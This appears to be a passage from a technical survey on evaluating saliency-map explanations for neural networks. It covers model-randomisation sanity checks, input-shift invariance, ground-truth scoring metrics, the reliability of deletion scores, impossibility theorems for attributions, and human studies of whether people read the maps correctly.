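Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail these checks. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, everything but the digit is blank, so even a random network may respond to the digit. Correct maps for the trained and random networks would then both highlight it. The same problem arises with shuffled labels, because a network still has to use the ink to memorise them.

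They therefore designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the incomplete images. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. A third task used pairs of photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, in which only one determined the label. In the maps they show, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlight the relevant object and differ clearly from the maps for a random network.

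This counterexample refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It is weaker evidence that the method is as good as the gradient, because Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores. In BAM's earlier comparison of trained networks, the guided backpropagation maps showed a dog's edges in much the same way for each network.

Binder and colleagues argue that a correct map may also stay similar because a partly randomised network keeps some of its structure. Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether its weights are learned or random. A faithful map would then give the lake a score of about zero before and after randomisation.

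Strongly active regions also tend to stay important when a model's weights are randomized, even though the output changes. Suppose a unit receives signals from two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other, and its weights are random with an average of zero. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much.

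Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores were still strongly correlated with the original ones. A map that changed completely would have been wrong, because much of the network's behaviour had not changed.

### Noise gets the best score

The similarity measures have a different problem, which is that they reward noise. For each patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies a number that compares the average scores by a fraction that compares how the scores vary:

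$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where cov is the covariance, var the variance and $c$ a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and $c = 0.0009$, the fraction is about 0.01, so SSIM is close to zero and the method appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they did so well.

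Binder and colleagues found that saliency methods ranked differently when they altered the image instead of the network. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how much the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the gradient, input times gradient and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three under randomisation. Blurring has the usual problems of deletion tests, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge, so neither ranking is authoritative. They conclude that randomisation should be used only as a yes/no test of whether the map responds to the weights, not to rank the methods that pass.

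Even a yes/no answer about whether a map changed depends on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which builds explanations into a vision transformer, compared maps for 28 images before and after full randomisation. Cosine similarity compares two maps as lists of numbers and is 1 if the lists are proportional. The last column gives the overlap between the top 10% of pixels or patches in the two maps, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

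| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH-ViT's own maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

By cosine similarity, RISE's map hardly changes with the weights, but by the other two measures the new map is unrelated to the old one. Smooth maps can cause this disagreement. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank their pixels in opposite orders but have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The paper describes integrated gradients as the most clearly sensitive method by all four of its measures, but RISE, Grad-CAM and qZACH-ViT's own maps all have lower rank correlation and overlap, which makes them more sensitive by those two measures.

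Whether a method passes also depends on the threshold. Adebayo and colleagues did not set one, so *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) required an average SSIM of at most 0.99 when one layer at a time is randomised. All seven methods tested, including guided backpropagation, passed on all five networks. But this threshold is very lenient. On Inception v3, a method would pass even if randomising 16 of the 17 blocks had no effect and randomising the other lowered SSIM to 0.8, because the average would be about 0.988.

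Sriram and Conati add that Adebayo referred them to a later paper, which reports that the original experiment used faulty implementations of guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM. If so, that may explain why those maps did not change at all, but it probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation maps changed less than gradient maps.

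### Proposed repairs

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two changes to the weight check. To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, *Smooth MPRT* averages the maps for 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the input upwards, so that no learned features remain in the lower layers. Gradient-based methods did noticeably worse under this test, whereas guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods fell only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

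*Efficient MPRT* doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores in each map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after full randomisation:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map for the randomised network. Entropy is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a more complex map, so a larger increase counts as better. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad.

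This measure has a serious weakness, because a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the highlights from a dog to the grass without changing their values, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though its map had changed. In some of the experiments, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad ranked below a method that assigns scores at random.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves, from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after minor disturbances to the image or the network, and respond to severe ones. Averaged over their 16 settings, the original test scored 0.61, the smooth version 0.62 and the efficient one 0.65. These improvements are small, and choosing a saliency method based on any of the three rankings would be hard to justify. The results were clearer when read as a yes/no test,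 since every method's maps changed to some extent.

Binder and colleagues suggest leaving out features that the unrandomised layers do not use, and subtracting the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. These repairs address the problem more directly, but the researchers admit that both are hard to define precisely or must be designed for a particular type of network.

More recent papers still use the weight check, with some precautions:

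- *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised a network from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. For one pair of images, randomising a single layer usually left a correlation of about 0.1, but for one layer it was 0.92. That layer may have had little effect on the output, so it would help to report the change in the output as well.
- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that maps from a method called SplitLRP were almost identical after it randomised the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. Since the rest of the network was intact, the result shows that the maps hardly depend on those three layers, but not that they ignore the whole network.
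- *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised every convolutional and linear layer of ResNet-50. The output then no longer depended on the image patches that LIME and KernelSHAP use, so both methods gave constant maps. The paper counts these maps as having zero similarity to the originals.
- *GNN-VIEW* (2026) used five sets of random weights for a network similar to GraphCast, a weather-forecasting model, and reports good results for integrated gradients and input times gradient. It also compares the map with the input itself, which is a useful way to find out whether a method mostly reproduces the input.

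### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, test the opposite requirement, that a map should not change when the network's behaviour doesn't. They add a constant $m$ to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer to cancel it. If a unit originally computes $w^Tx+b$, its new bias is $b-w^Tm$, and

$$w^T(x+m)+b-w^Tm = w^Tx+b.$$

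Every later layer receives the same signals as before, so the output and the gradient are unchanged.

The linear model $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$ takes two pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black. For a white pixel followed by a black one, the input is $(1,0)$ and the output is 2. If we subtract 1 from every pixel, white becomes 0 and black becomes −1, so the input becomes $(0,-1)$. Giving the model a bias of 3 keeps the output at $0-1+3=2$.

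| Method | Original scores | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Input times gradient | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that classified 98.3% of handwritten digits correctly. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed, input times gradient failed, and integrated gradients passed with a black baseline but failed with a zero baseline. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

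The two maps in this test differ because a baseline of zero means a black image before the shift and a white one after it. The scores $(0,-1)$ correctly describe the difference from a white image, since making the second pixel black lowers the output by 1. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, nevertheless treats any change in this test as unwanted sensitivity.

The natural remedy is to shift the baseline along with the input. Integrated gradients then gives the same map before and after the shift for any network, because the difference between input and baseline is unchanged and the adjusted network responds along the new path as the original did along the old one. The black baseline passed because Kindermans and colleagues recalculated it from the lowest pixel value in the shifted data.

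That rule fails if the shift differs from pixel to pixel, as they showed by adding a checkerboard. In the linear model, subtracting 0.5 from the second pixel only makes the lowest value in the data −0.5, so the rule gives a baseline of $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and scores of $(3,0)$. Applying the same shift to the original baseline gives $(0,-0.5)$ and the correct scores of $(2,0)$, so the fault lies in the rule for choosing the baseline, not in integrated gradients.

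Adjusting the baseline helps only if the user knows how the data was prepared, and input times gradient has no baseline to adjust. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat to design a shift in the input. Several methods then showed a cat as the explanation for a handwritten digit, while the network's prediction stayed the same. A person would notice the cat, but the researchers point out that a similar manipulation of audio or text might go undetected.

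*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) changes a model's weights without changing its function, to test whether decisions based on the gradients of the weights, such as which weights to remove, stay the same. It calls the input shift an analogue of this test.

### A method can pass and still be wrong

An edge detector would fail the weight check but pass the uniform-shift test, because subtracting 1 from every pixel leaves the differences between pixels unchanged. A method that drew new random noise each time would do the reverse. Using both tests therefore rules out more bad methods than using either alone.

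Failing the weight check shows that a method is insensitive to something that should matter, provided that the correct map should have changed. Passing shows much less, because a method can pass both randomisation checks and still produce useless maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. It is easy to construct a method that shows why, such as one that computes the gradient and turns the map upside down. Its map changes whenever the gradient does, so it gets the same rank correlations as the gradient in both checks, and it also passes the input shift. But if a network relied on a wolf's ears at the top of a photograph, the map would highlight the snow at the bottom.

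## Scoring a map and deciding what a pass or a failure shows

A comparison with a known answer would show that the upside-down map is wrong, because its highlights would miss the planted feature. But whether a map passes depends on the scoring formula, and some formulas give nearly useless maps a perfect score.

### What the common scores measure

Let $a_i$ be the score that a map gives feature $i$, and $g_i$ the correct score. Mean squared error, the main score in XAI-Units, is

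$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-g_i)^2.$$

Measuring the error in a map's scores requires an exact ground truth on the same scale as the map. A map that doubles every correct score has an error, even though it divides the credit in the right proportions.

Most image tests have a simpler ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 image benchmarks with a synthetic ground truth. Twelve of the 16 only mark each pixel as important or unimportant. The important pixels form a mask $M$, and a common score is the share of the map's total that falls inside it:

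$$\frac{\sum_{i\in M}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this share precision and combine it with recall:

$$\mathrm{Precision}=\frac{\sum_i |a_i g_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|},\qquad \mathrm{Recall}=\frac{\sum_i |a_i g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}.$$

These are "soft" versions of the usual measures because each pixel counts in proportion to its score. Zhang and colleagues first scale the map to lie between −1 and 1 so that recall can't exceed 1. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, is high only if precision $P$ and recall $R$ are both high.

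For example, suppose an image has 1,000 pixels and the planted feature is a 10 × 10 pixel square. The ground truth is 1 inside the square and 0 outside.

| Map | Squared error | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the whole square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on a single pixel of the square | 0.099 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1 on the square's outline (36 pixels) | 0.064 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
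| 1 on the square, 0.1 everywhere else | 0.009 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 everywhere | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 0 everywhere | 0.1 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

Precision alone gives a perfect score to the map with a single pixel, and a much lower score to the map that shows the whole square but also faintly highlights the background. Recall corrects this only if the network uses the whole square. If it uses one pixel, the single-pixel map is right and the mask is wrong. Zhang and colleagues can justify recall because they designed their network so that every relevant pixel affects the output equally.

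Two scores with the same name can also measure different things. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a mosaic, two of them from the class that the map should explain. They define recall as

$$\frac{\text{positive scores on the target photographs}}{\text{positive scores on them}+\text{size of negative scores on them}}.$$

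Under Fresz and colleagues' scoring, a map with one positive pixel on a target photograph has no negative scores, so its recall and F1 are both 1. They acknowledge that a method could exploit their scores in this way. Zhang and colleagues' formulas give the same map an F1 close to zero.

### Maps that pass without using the network

A map of zeros passes any test that only penalises scores on unimportant features. It can also have a low squared error if the planted feature is small. In the example the error is 0.1, and it would be 0.01 if the square covered 1% of the image.

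A uniform map always has a recall of 1, and its precision is the fraction $p$ of the image that the relevant pixels cover. Its F1 is therefore $2p/(1+p)$, which reaches 0.5 when $p$ is one third. Zhang and colleagues use a pass mark of 0.5, which excludes uniform maps only if the relevant pixels cover less than a third of the image.

An edge detector passes more easily, because on a plain background it would find the outline of the square and get an F1 of about 0.53 without any information about the network. It can also do well on deletion tests. Tomsett and colleagues deleted pixels from the lowest score to the highest, so a good map should keep the network's confidence high for as long as possible. The edge detector was among the best methods. It gives low scores to large areas of one colour, and replacing them with the average colour removes little that the network needs.

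A simple precaution is to run these maps through the test alongside the real methods and require each method to beat all of them. Comparing maps from two networks also helps, because these maps don't change with the network.

### Scaling and signs

A uniform map with a value of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.09 in the example, slightly less than the map of zeros has. If software rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, the error becomes 0.9.

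Rescaling can also affect whether a good map passes. Suppose a map gives one pixel of the square a score of 1, the other 99 a score of 0.1, and the background zero. Its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.109 and its F1 about 0.20, so it fails. Yang and Kim explain in an appendix that they cap the most extreme values at the 99th percentile before rescaling. Here the cap would give all 100 pixels the same value and raise the F1 to 1.

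How a score treats negative values matters just as much. DeepSHAP passed on AttributionLab's colour network when the score ignored signs and failed when it included them. Tomsett and colleagues found a similar effect with input times gradient and SHAP, which did well when deletion started with the highest-scoring pixels but worse than random deletion when it started with the lowest. The lowest-scoring pixels are the most negative ones, rather than those closest to zero, so they represent evidence against the class. Removing them should raise the network's confidence, but it was already above 0.99 for 59% of the images and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, both methods did better than random deletion.

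### Chance and sample size

A region chosen at random gets about 50% on BAM's input dependence rate, the percentage of images in which a pasted object scores lower than the scenery it covers. With 100 pairs of images, the standard error of that percentage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05.$$

A result of 60% is therefore only two standard errors above chance, and a method that guessed would do at least that well about 2.8% of the time. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error falls to 1.6 percentage points and 60% would be convincing. Yang and Kim ran ten trials of 100 pairs and reported the standard deviation across trials, which describes the uncertainty of one trial. The average of all ten is about three times as precise, if the trials used different images.

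If the score is the share of the saliency map that falls inside a mask, chance is the fraction of the image that the mask covers. A share of 55% is barely better than chance on a mosaic where half the photographs belong to the target class, but it would be excellent for a trigger that covers 4% of the image.

When two methods are tested on the same images, their pass rates alone don't show whether the difference between them is luck. It also matters how many images they disagree on. Suppose one method passes on 70 of 100 images and the other on 62. If they disagree on only 12 images, the first passed on 10 of those and the second on 2, and luck would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If they disagree on 40, the split is 24 to 16, which could easily be luck.

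Testing on more images also can't replace testing on more networks. A thousand images may be enough to measure precisely how a method performs on one network, but the result may differ on a second network with the same accuracy. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks for each of their datasets, each from different random weights.

### Whether the scores are reliable

Psychologists often have to judge a test without knowing the true value of what it measures. They ask at least whether its results are consistent, because a test can't be valid if it is unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues applied this idea to deletion scores. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the same saliency methods, and measured agreement between the rankings with Krippendorff's alpha:

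$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give an alpha of 1, and random ones give about 0.

The experiment used a small network that classified 86% of 10,000 test photographs correctly, four saliency methods and an edge detector. The highest alpha was 0.48, and researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. Without the edge detector, which consistently ranked near one end, the highest alpha was 0.37. Replacing deleted pixels with random colours instead of the average colour changed which method came first. The correlation between the deletion score and a score that changes one pixel at a time ranged from 0 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method.

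These results make it risky to use a deletion score to choose a map for a single image. They are less of a problem for averages over many images. If one method beats another on 60% of images, a test on 10,000 images will clearly show which is better on average, even though predicting the same winner for the next image will be wrong 40% of the time. A low alpha may also reflect real differences, because different methods may work better on different images. Tomsett and colleagues had no ground truth to distinguish this explanation from a fault in the score. They also describe their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not a general finding.

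Fresz and colleagues later found much better agreement using their mosaics. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, alpha was 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars, and 0.71 across 1,000 classes of photographs. For VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. The comparison with the earlier study is rough because alpha depends on which methods are included. Adding a method that always ranks first or last can raise it, as the edge detector showed.

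High agreement also doesn't make a score valid. Precision would rank the single-pixel map at or near the top for every image, so it could be very consistent and still reward the wrong map. Fresz and colleagues found that their scores usually produced different rankings. B-cos networks, which produce their own maps, had high precision but almost no specificity. Specificity depends on negative values, and B-cos maps contain hardly any.

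Other researchers have extended the approach. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) also measures alpha, but tries to raise it by changing how the networks are trained. Any improvement applies to networks trained that way, which may not include the one a user wants to explain. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) computes each measure twice and correlates the results. Tomsett and colleagues did not need that check because their methods gave the same map every time, but it would be useful for LIME or KernelSHAP, which rely on random samples.

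If synthetic benchmarks measured one underlying quality, they should roughly agree on which methods are best, but the review of 16 benchmarks found no such consensus. Some of the disagreement is probably legitimate, since the benchmarks use different networks, tasks and scores. Certain methods never come first, which the reviewers take as a possible sign that they are unreliable. This is weak evidence because the benchmarks tested 32 methods between them, so if each has one winner, at least 16 methods cannot win any, however good they are. Also, 13 of the 32 appeared in only one study, so they had few chances to win.

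### What one failure proves

Zhang and colleagues give a definition that makes the logic of a test explicit. A method $\mathcal A$ is faithful for a class of models $\mathcal F$ at the pass mark $\gamma$ if

$$M(\mathcal A(f,D),f,D)\ge\gamma \quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F,$$

where $D$ is the data and $M$ is the score. One network with a score below $\gamma$ is a counterexample and refutes the general claim. A pass on one network, or on fifty, leaves the claim unproved, because the method might fail on the next.

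A counterexample refutes only the claim about the exact version of the method tested. Integrated gradients passed on the colour network once it had the right baseline, so its earlier failure counts against only one setting. The result can also depend on the pass mark. LIME with the Quickshift algorithm, which divides an image into patches, passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6, and no theory determines which mark is right.

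Most users, however, want to know whether a method will probably work on their own network, not whether it works on every possible one, and a pass can help them judge that. Suppose good methods pass a test 95% of the time and poor ones 60% of the time, and a method is equally likely to be good or poor. After a pass, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 61%. After a failure, it drops to 11%. If only 10% of poor methods passed, a pass would raise the probability to 90%. Nobody knows these rates for real methods, but trying uniform maps and edge detectors is a quick way to find out whether a test is too easy.

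### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues limit what a user can infer even when a method computes its scores perfectly. They apply to methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, and to questions about the model's behaviour near the input. For example, someone refused a loan might ask whether a slightly higher income would help.

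The main theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range that the question concerns. Second, the class of models must include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the chosen behaviour is also piecewise linear.

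In the earlier example, $x$ and $3x-x^2$ get the same score even though a small increase in $x$ raises the first and lowers the second. The proof extends this to any score, even a negative one, by keeping a function's behaviour near the input fixed and changing the function elsewhere, including at the baseline. The argument also applies to models with several features, because linearity requires a function of one feature to get the same score within such a model as on its own.

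For any rule that reads the answer off the score, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects, say, a falling output, and specificity is the rate at which it recognises a rising one. A rule with a sensitivity of 90% has a specificity of at most 10%, which random guessing could match. Both rates are for the worst model in the class, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the methods fail on typical networks.

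Two more results suggest the problem is not confined to rare cases. A complete and linear score has the wrong sign at $x=1$ more than a quarter of the time for the simple models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline meets a certain condition. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets and moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

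For a linear model, however, all these methods recover the local behaviour. The gradient, whenever it exists, also gives the correct answer for a small enough change in a feature. A user can also query the model directly instead of computing a map. If each random query has a 10% chance of showing that a feature matters, 22 queries will show it about 90% of the time. But the number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect more than 90% of effects above a given size, with no false alarms, if the model's output can't change too abruptly.

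The choice of test should start from the question that the user will ask. SHAP could match an exact ground truth for the change from a baseline and still be useless to the loan applicant. A test for the applicant's purpose should include pairs like the two functions above, with the same total change and opposite local slopes, and score the answer to the applicant's question instead of the map. The dummy condition is still useful despite the theorems, because if integrated gradients gives a feature a non-zero score, the output must depend on that feature somewhere between the baseline and the input, although perhaps not near the input.

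*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit. Standard attributions can't represent very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but attributions to groups of features can. This result supports the paper's own method, which scores groups, but it also suggests that tests should include cases where only a group score makes sense.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones, though they don't claim that success on BAM guarantees success on real photographs. If they are right, a failure on a small test is useful even to someone who never works with composite images like BAM's.

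Some evidence fits the idea that methods that fail a simple test also fail harder ones. In SMERF, methods that struggled on a black background did even worse on photographs of stadiums. Zhang and colleagues saw DeepSHAP's conflicting signs on both their colour network and VGG16. In the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients did badly on both tables and images. But every other method also did badly on images, including those that had done well on tables, so failing on tables, the easier task, didn't help predict which methods would fail on images.

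There is evidence on the other side too. In XAI-Units, integrated gradients had a lower error on conflicts with trained networks than with hand-built ones. Tomsett and colleagues mention in a footnote that they obtained ground-truth maps for very simple models in early experiments, but that the results were of little use because they did not indicate how the methods and scores would behave with more complex models and data. They give no figures, so it is hard to know how large the discrepancy was.

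Part of the difficulty is that a simpler network is not always easier to explain, as the hand-built conflicts showed. A failure is more likely to carry over to a harder case when its cause is also present there, as a software fault would be. The reason a method failed is therefore a better guide than how easy the test was.

### The method or the model

A low score can mean either that the method failed to find what the network uses or that the network uses something unexpected. Fresz and colleagues illustrate this with mosaics of two similar dog breeds, the Bernese and the Greater Swiss Mountain Dog, on which precision was much lower than on mosaics with cats and cars. A network that can hardly tell the breeds apart will find evidence for a Bernese in photographs of either one. A faithful map should then highlight both, but the score would count half of those highlights as errors.

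They recommend reading a map's score together with the network's accuracy. Yang and Kim score only images that the network classifies correctly, so that the network's mistakes don't count against the method. Both precautions help, but an accurate network may not use the features that the test expects it to use. Zhang and colleagues' network, for example, classified every image correctly without needing the central objects.

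A strange highlight may be correct. B-cos maps often highlight the upper left corner of an image, where there is usually nothing of interest. B-cos networks have no bias terms, the constants that ordinary networks add at each layer, and Fresz and colleagues suggest that the networks may use the image's edges as a substitute. If so, the map accurately shows the network's odd behaviour. B-cos also requires its own trained weights, so comparing its map with another method's map of an ordinary network changes both the method and the model.

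Comparing several methods on the same image helps locate the cause of a failure. If only one method fails, that method is more likely to be at fault, but if they all fail, the problem may be in the network or the ground truth. On the mountain dogs dataset, the results of some methods, including Grad-CAM and SHAP, were almost perfectly correlated, while correlations on the other datasets were lower. This is consistent with a shared cause in the network or the images, but it is not conclusive, because methods can also share a weakness. For example, several of them depend on gradients, and a ReLU in its flat region would distort the results of all of those.

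The most direct solution is to establish how the network behaves without using a saliency map, either by setting its weights or by measuring how its output changes when part of the input changes. A failure can still come from the method, its settings, the software or the definition of the correct score, but these are easier to vary one at a time.

### Methods fitted to the tests

Once a test is public, a designer can adjust a method until it passes. Suppose someone adds a final step that sets the saliency score to zero at every pixel of the image's most common colour. On AttributionLab's colour images, this removes exactly the background and raises precision to 1, although the step uses no information about the network. On a photograph of a ship, the same step might remove the sea from the map, even if the network recognises ships by the water around them.

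Designers can tune a method without intending to cheat. Most methods have settings, such as a baseline, a number of samples or a way of dividing the image, and designers naturally report the best result. If a designer tries 20 settings that all perform at chance on 100 pairs of images, the probability that at least one scores 60% or higher is about 44%, assuming the results are independent. The same 60% is much better evidence if the designer chose the setting in advance.

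Correcting a method after it fails a test is not necessarily tuning it to the test. The correction to DeepLIFT in Captum followed a published specification and would have been right without the test. Choosing the true background as the baseline for integrated gradients is more ambiguous. The choice follows from what a baseline means, but a user with an ordinary network can't look up the right colour.

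Fresh cases are the best protection against tuning a method to the test. An evaluator can give a hand-built tabular model new random weights in seconds, and can make mosaics from any set of labelled photographs. The review classes 11 of the 16 image benchmarks as tied to predefined datasets, which makes tuning easier. Tomsett and colleagues advise designers of scores to look for ways to trick their own scores, and designers of methods to use more than one score. An evaluator could also keep some planted features secret until the method and its settings are final.

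## What small tests and human studies each measure

A method that passes every unit test, even on secret cases, may still not help the person looking at its maps. Suppose a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays relies on a tag that one hospital adds to its images, and an engineer has to decide whether the network is fit for use. A faithful map highlights the tag, but the engineer might not notice the highlight, might take it for noise, or might understand it and approve the network anyway because its diagnoses look right.

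Researchers can test whether a saliency map agrees with what the network uses, whether people read it correctly, and whether it leads them to better decisions. Unit tests address only the first. Human studies usually measure the second or the third, and when people do badly, it is often unclear whether the map or the reader caused the errors.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels. *Application-grounded* evaluation measures whether an explanation improves the results of real users doing their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (*forward simulation*), or say what would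 have to change for the model to give a different output (*counterfactual simulation*). *Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people and measures a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation contains.

Unit tests belong to the third level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider that level most suitable once human experiments have validated the stand-in, though it may also suit a method that is still immature or cases where human experiments would be unethical. This seems to put human studies first, whereas Yang and Kim describe their benchmark, BAM, as a low-effort check to run before human studies. The two positions can be reconciled, because a test of faithfulness needs human validation only when someone uses its result to predict that a method will help people. A map that credits a feature the network ignores is wrong regardless of how people respond to it.

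Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to find out which stand-ins predict real usefulness: build a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance as entries. Researchers could then look for factors that explain the pattern, such as the user's expertise or the time available. Each entry would require an expensive experiment in a real application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, reports that such experiments are rare in its field because they take a long time and each covers only one application. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which found that only about 20% of papers on automatic measures of explanation quality include a check on real users.

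### Whether people read the maps correctly

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how well people read saliency maps by adding written captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions naming the object replaced by random words, from none to all. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. For cabs, they concluded that all four networks relied more on the photograph than on the caption.

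Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged maps from the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker did six tasks for one network, covering the three classes and two methods (integrated gradients and SmoothGrad). In each task, the worker saw four images with their maps, rated the importance of the photograph and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence.

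The workers identified the more important part only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Counting each worker's six answers separately gives 300 answers and a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Answers from the same worker are probably related, which would widen the margin, but it still seems unlikely that people could read these maps reliably. Workers were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

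The result doesn't show whether the maps were unfaithful or the workers misread them. Suppose the caption covers 8% of an image with an average score of 0.6, and the photograph covers the rest with an average of 0.1. The caption looks much brighter, but the photograph has a higher total score because it contributes $0.92\times0.1=0.092$ to the image's average, compared with $0.08\times0.6=0.048$ for the caption. Workers would choose the caption if they judged by brightness and the photograph if they judged by the total. A unit test has to specify which measure to use, but a person looking at a heatmap usually isn't told.

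The ground truth is also more certain for the network trained with random captions (100% noise). Those captions don't help predict the label, so the photograph must matter more. For the network trained with perfect captions, high accuracy on photographs alone shows only that the photograph is sufficient, and the caption might have been sufficient too. For cabs, workers thought the caption mattered more to the network with perfect captions, and saw no clear difference for the network with random ones. The mistake about the random-caption network is therefore more convincing evidence against the maps.

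Kim and colleagues contrast these results with their own method, TCAV, which scores a concept instead of pixels. A user collects examples of a concept, such as striped textures, and a linear classifier learns to separate them from random images by their activations in one layer of the network. This gives a direction $v$ that points towards the concept. For each image $x$ of a class, the method calculates how the class score $h$ changes along that direction:

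$$S(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v,$$

where $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. It agreed closely with the approximate ground truth in the caption experiment. However, the 50 workers judged only saliency maps, so the experiment compares people's reading of one kind of explanation with the raw numbers of another.

### Whether the maps improve decisions

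In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs with each network's predictions and saliency maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend selling the network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some networks were sound, while others relied on the background, had learned from wrong labels, had random weights in the top layer, or were shown breeds absent from their training data.

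| Method | Sound network | Relies on background | Trained on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 | 2 |
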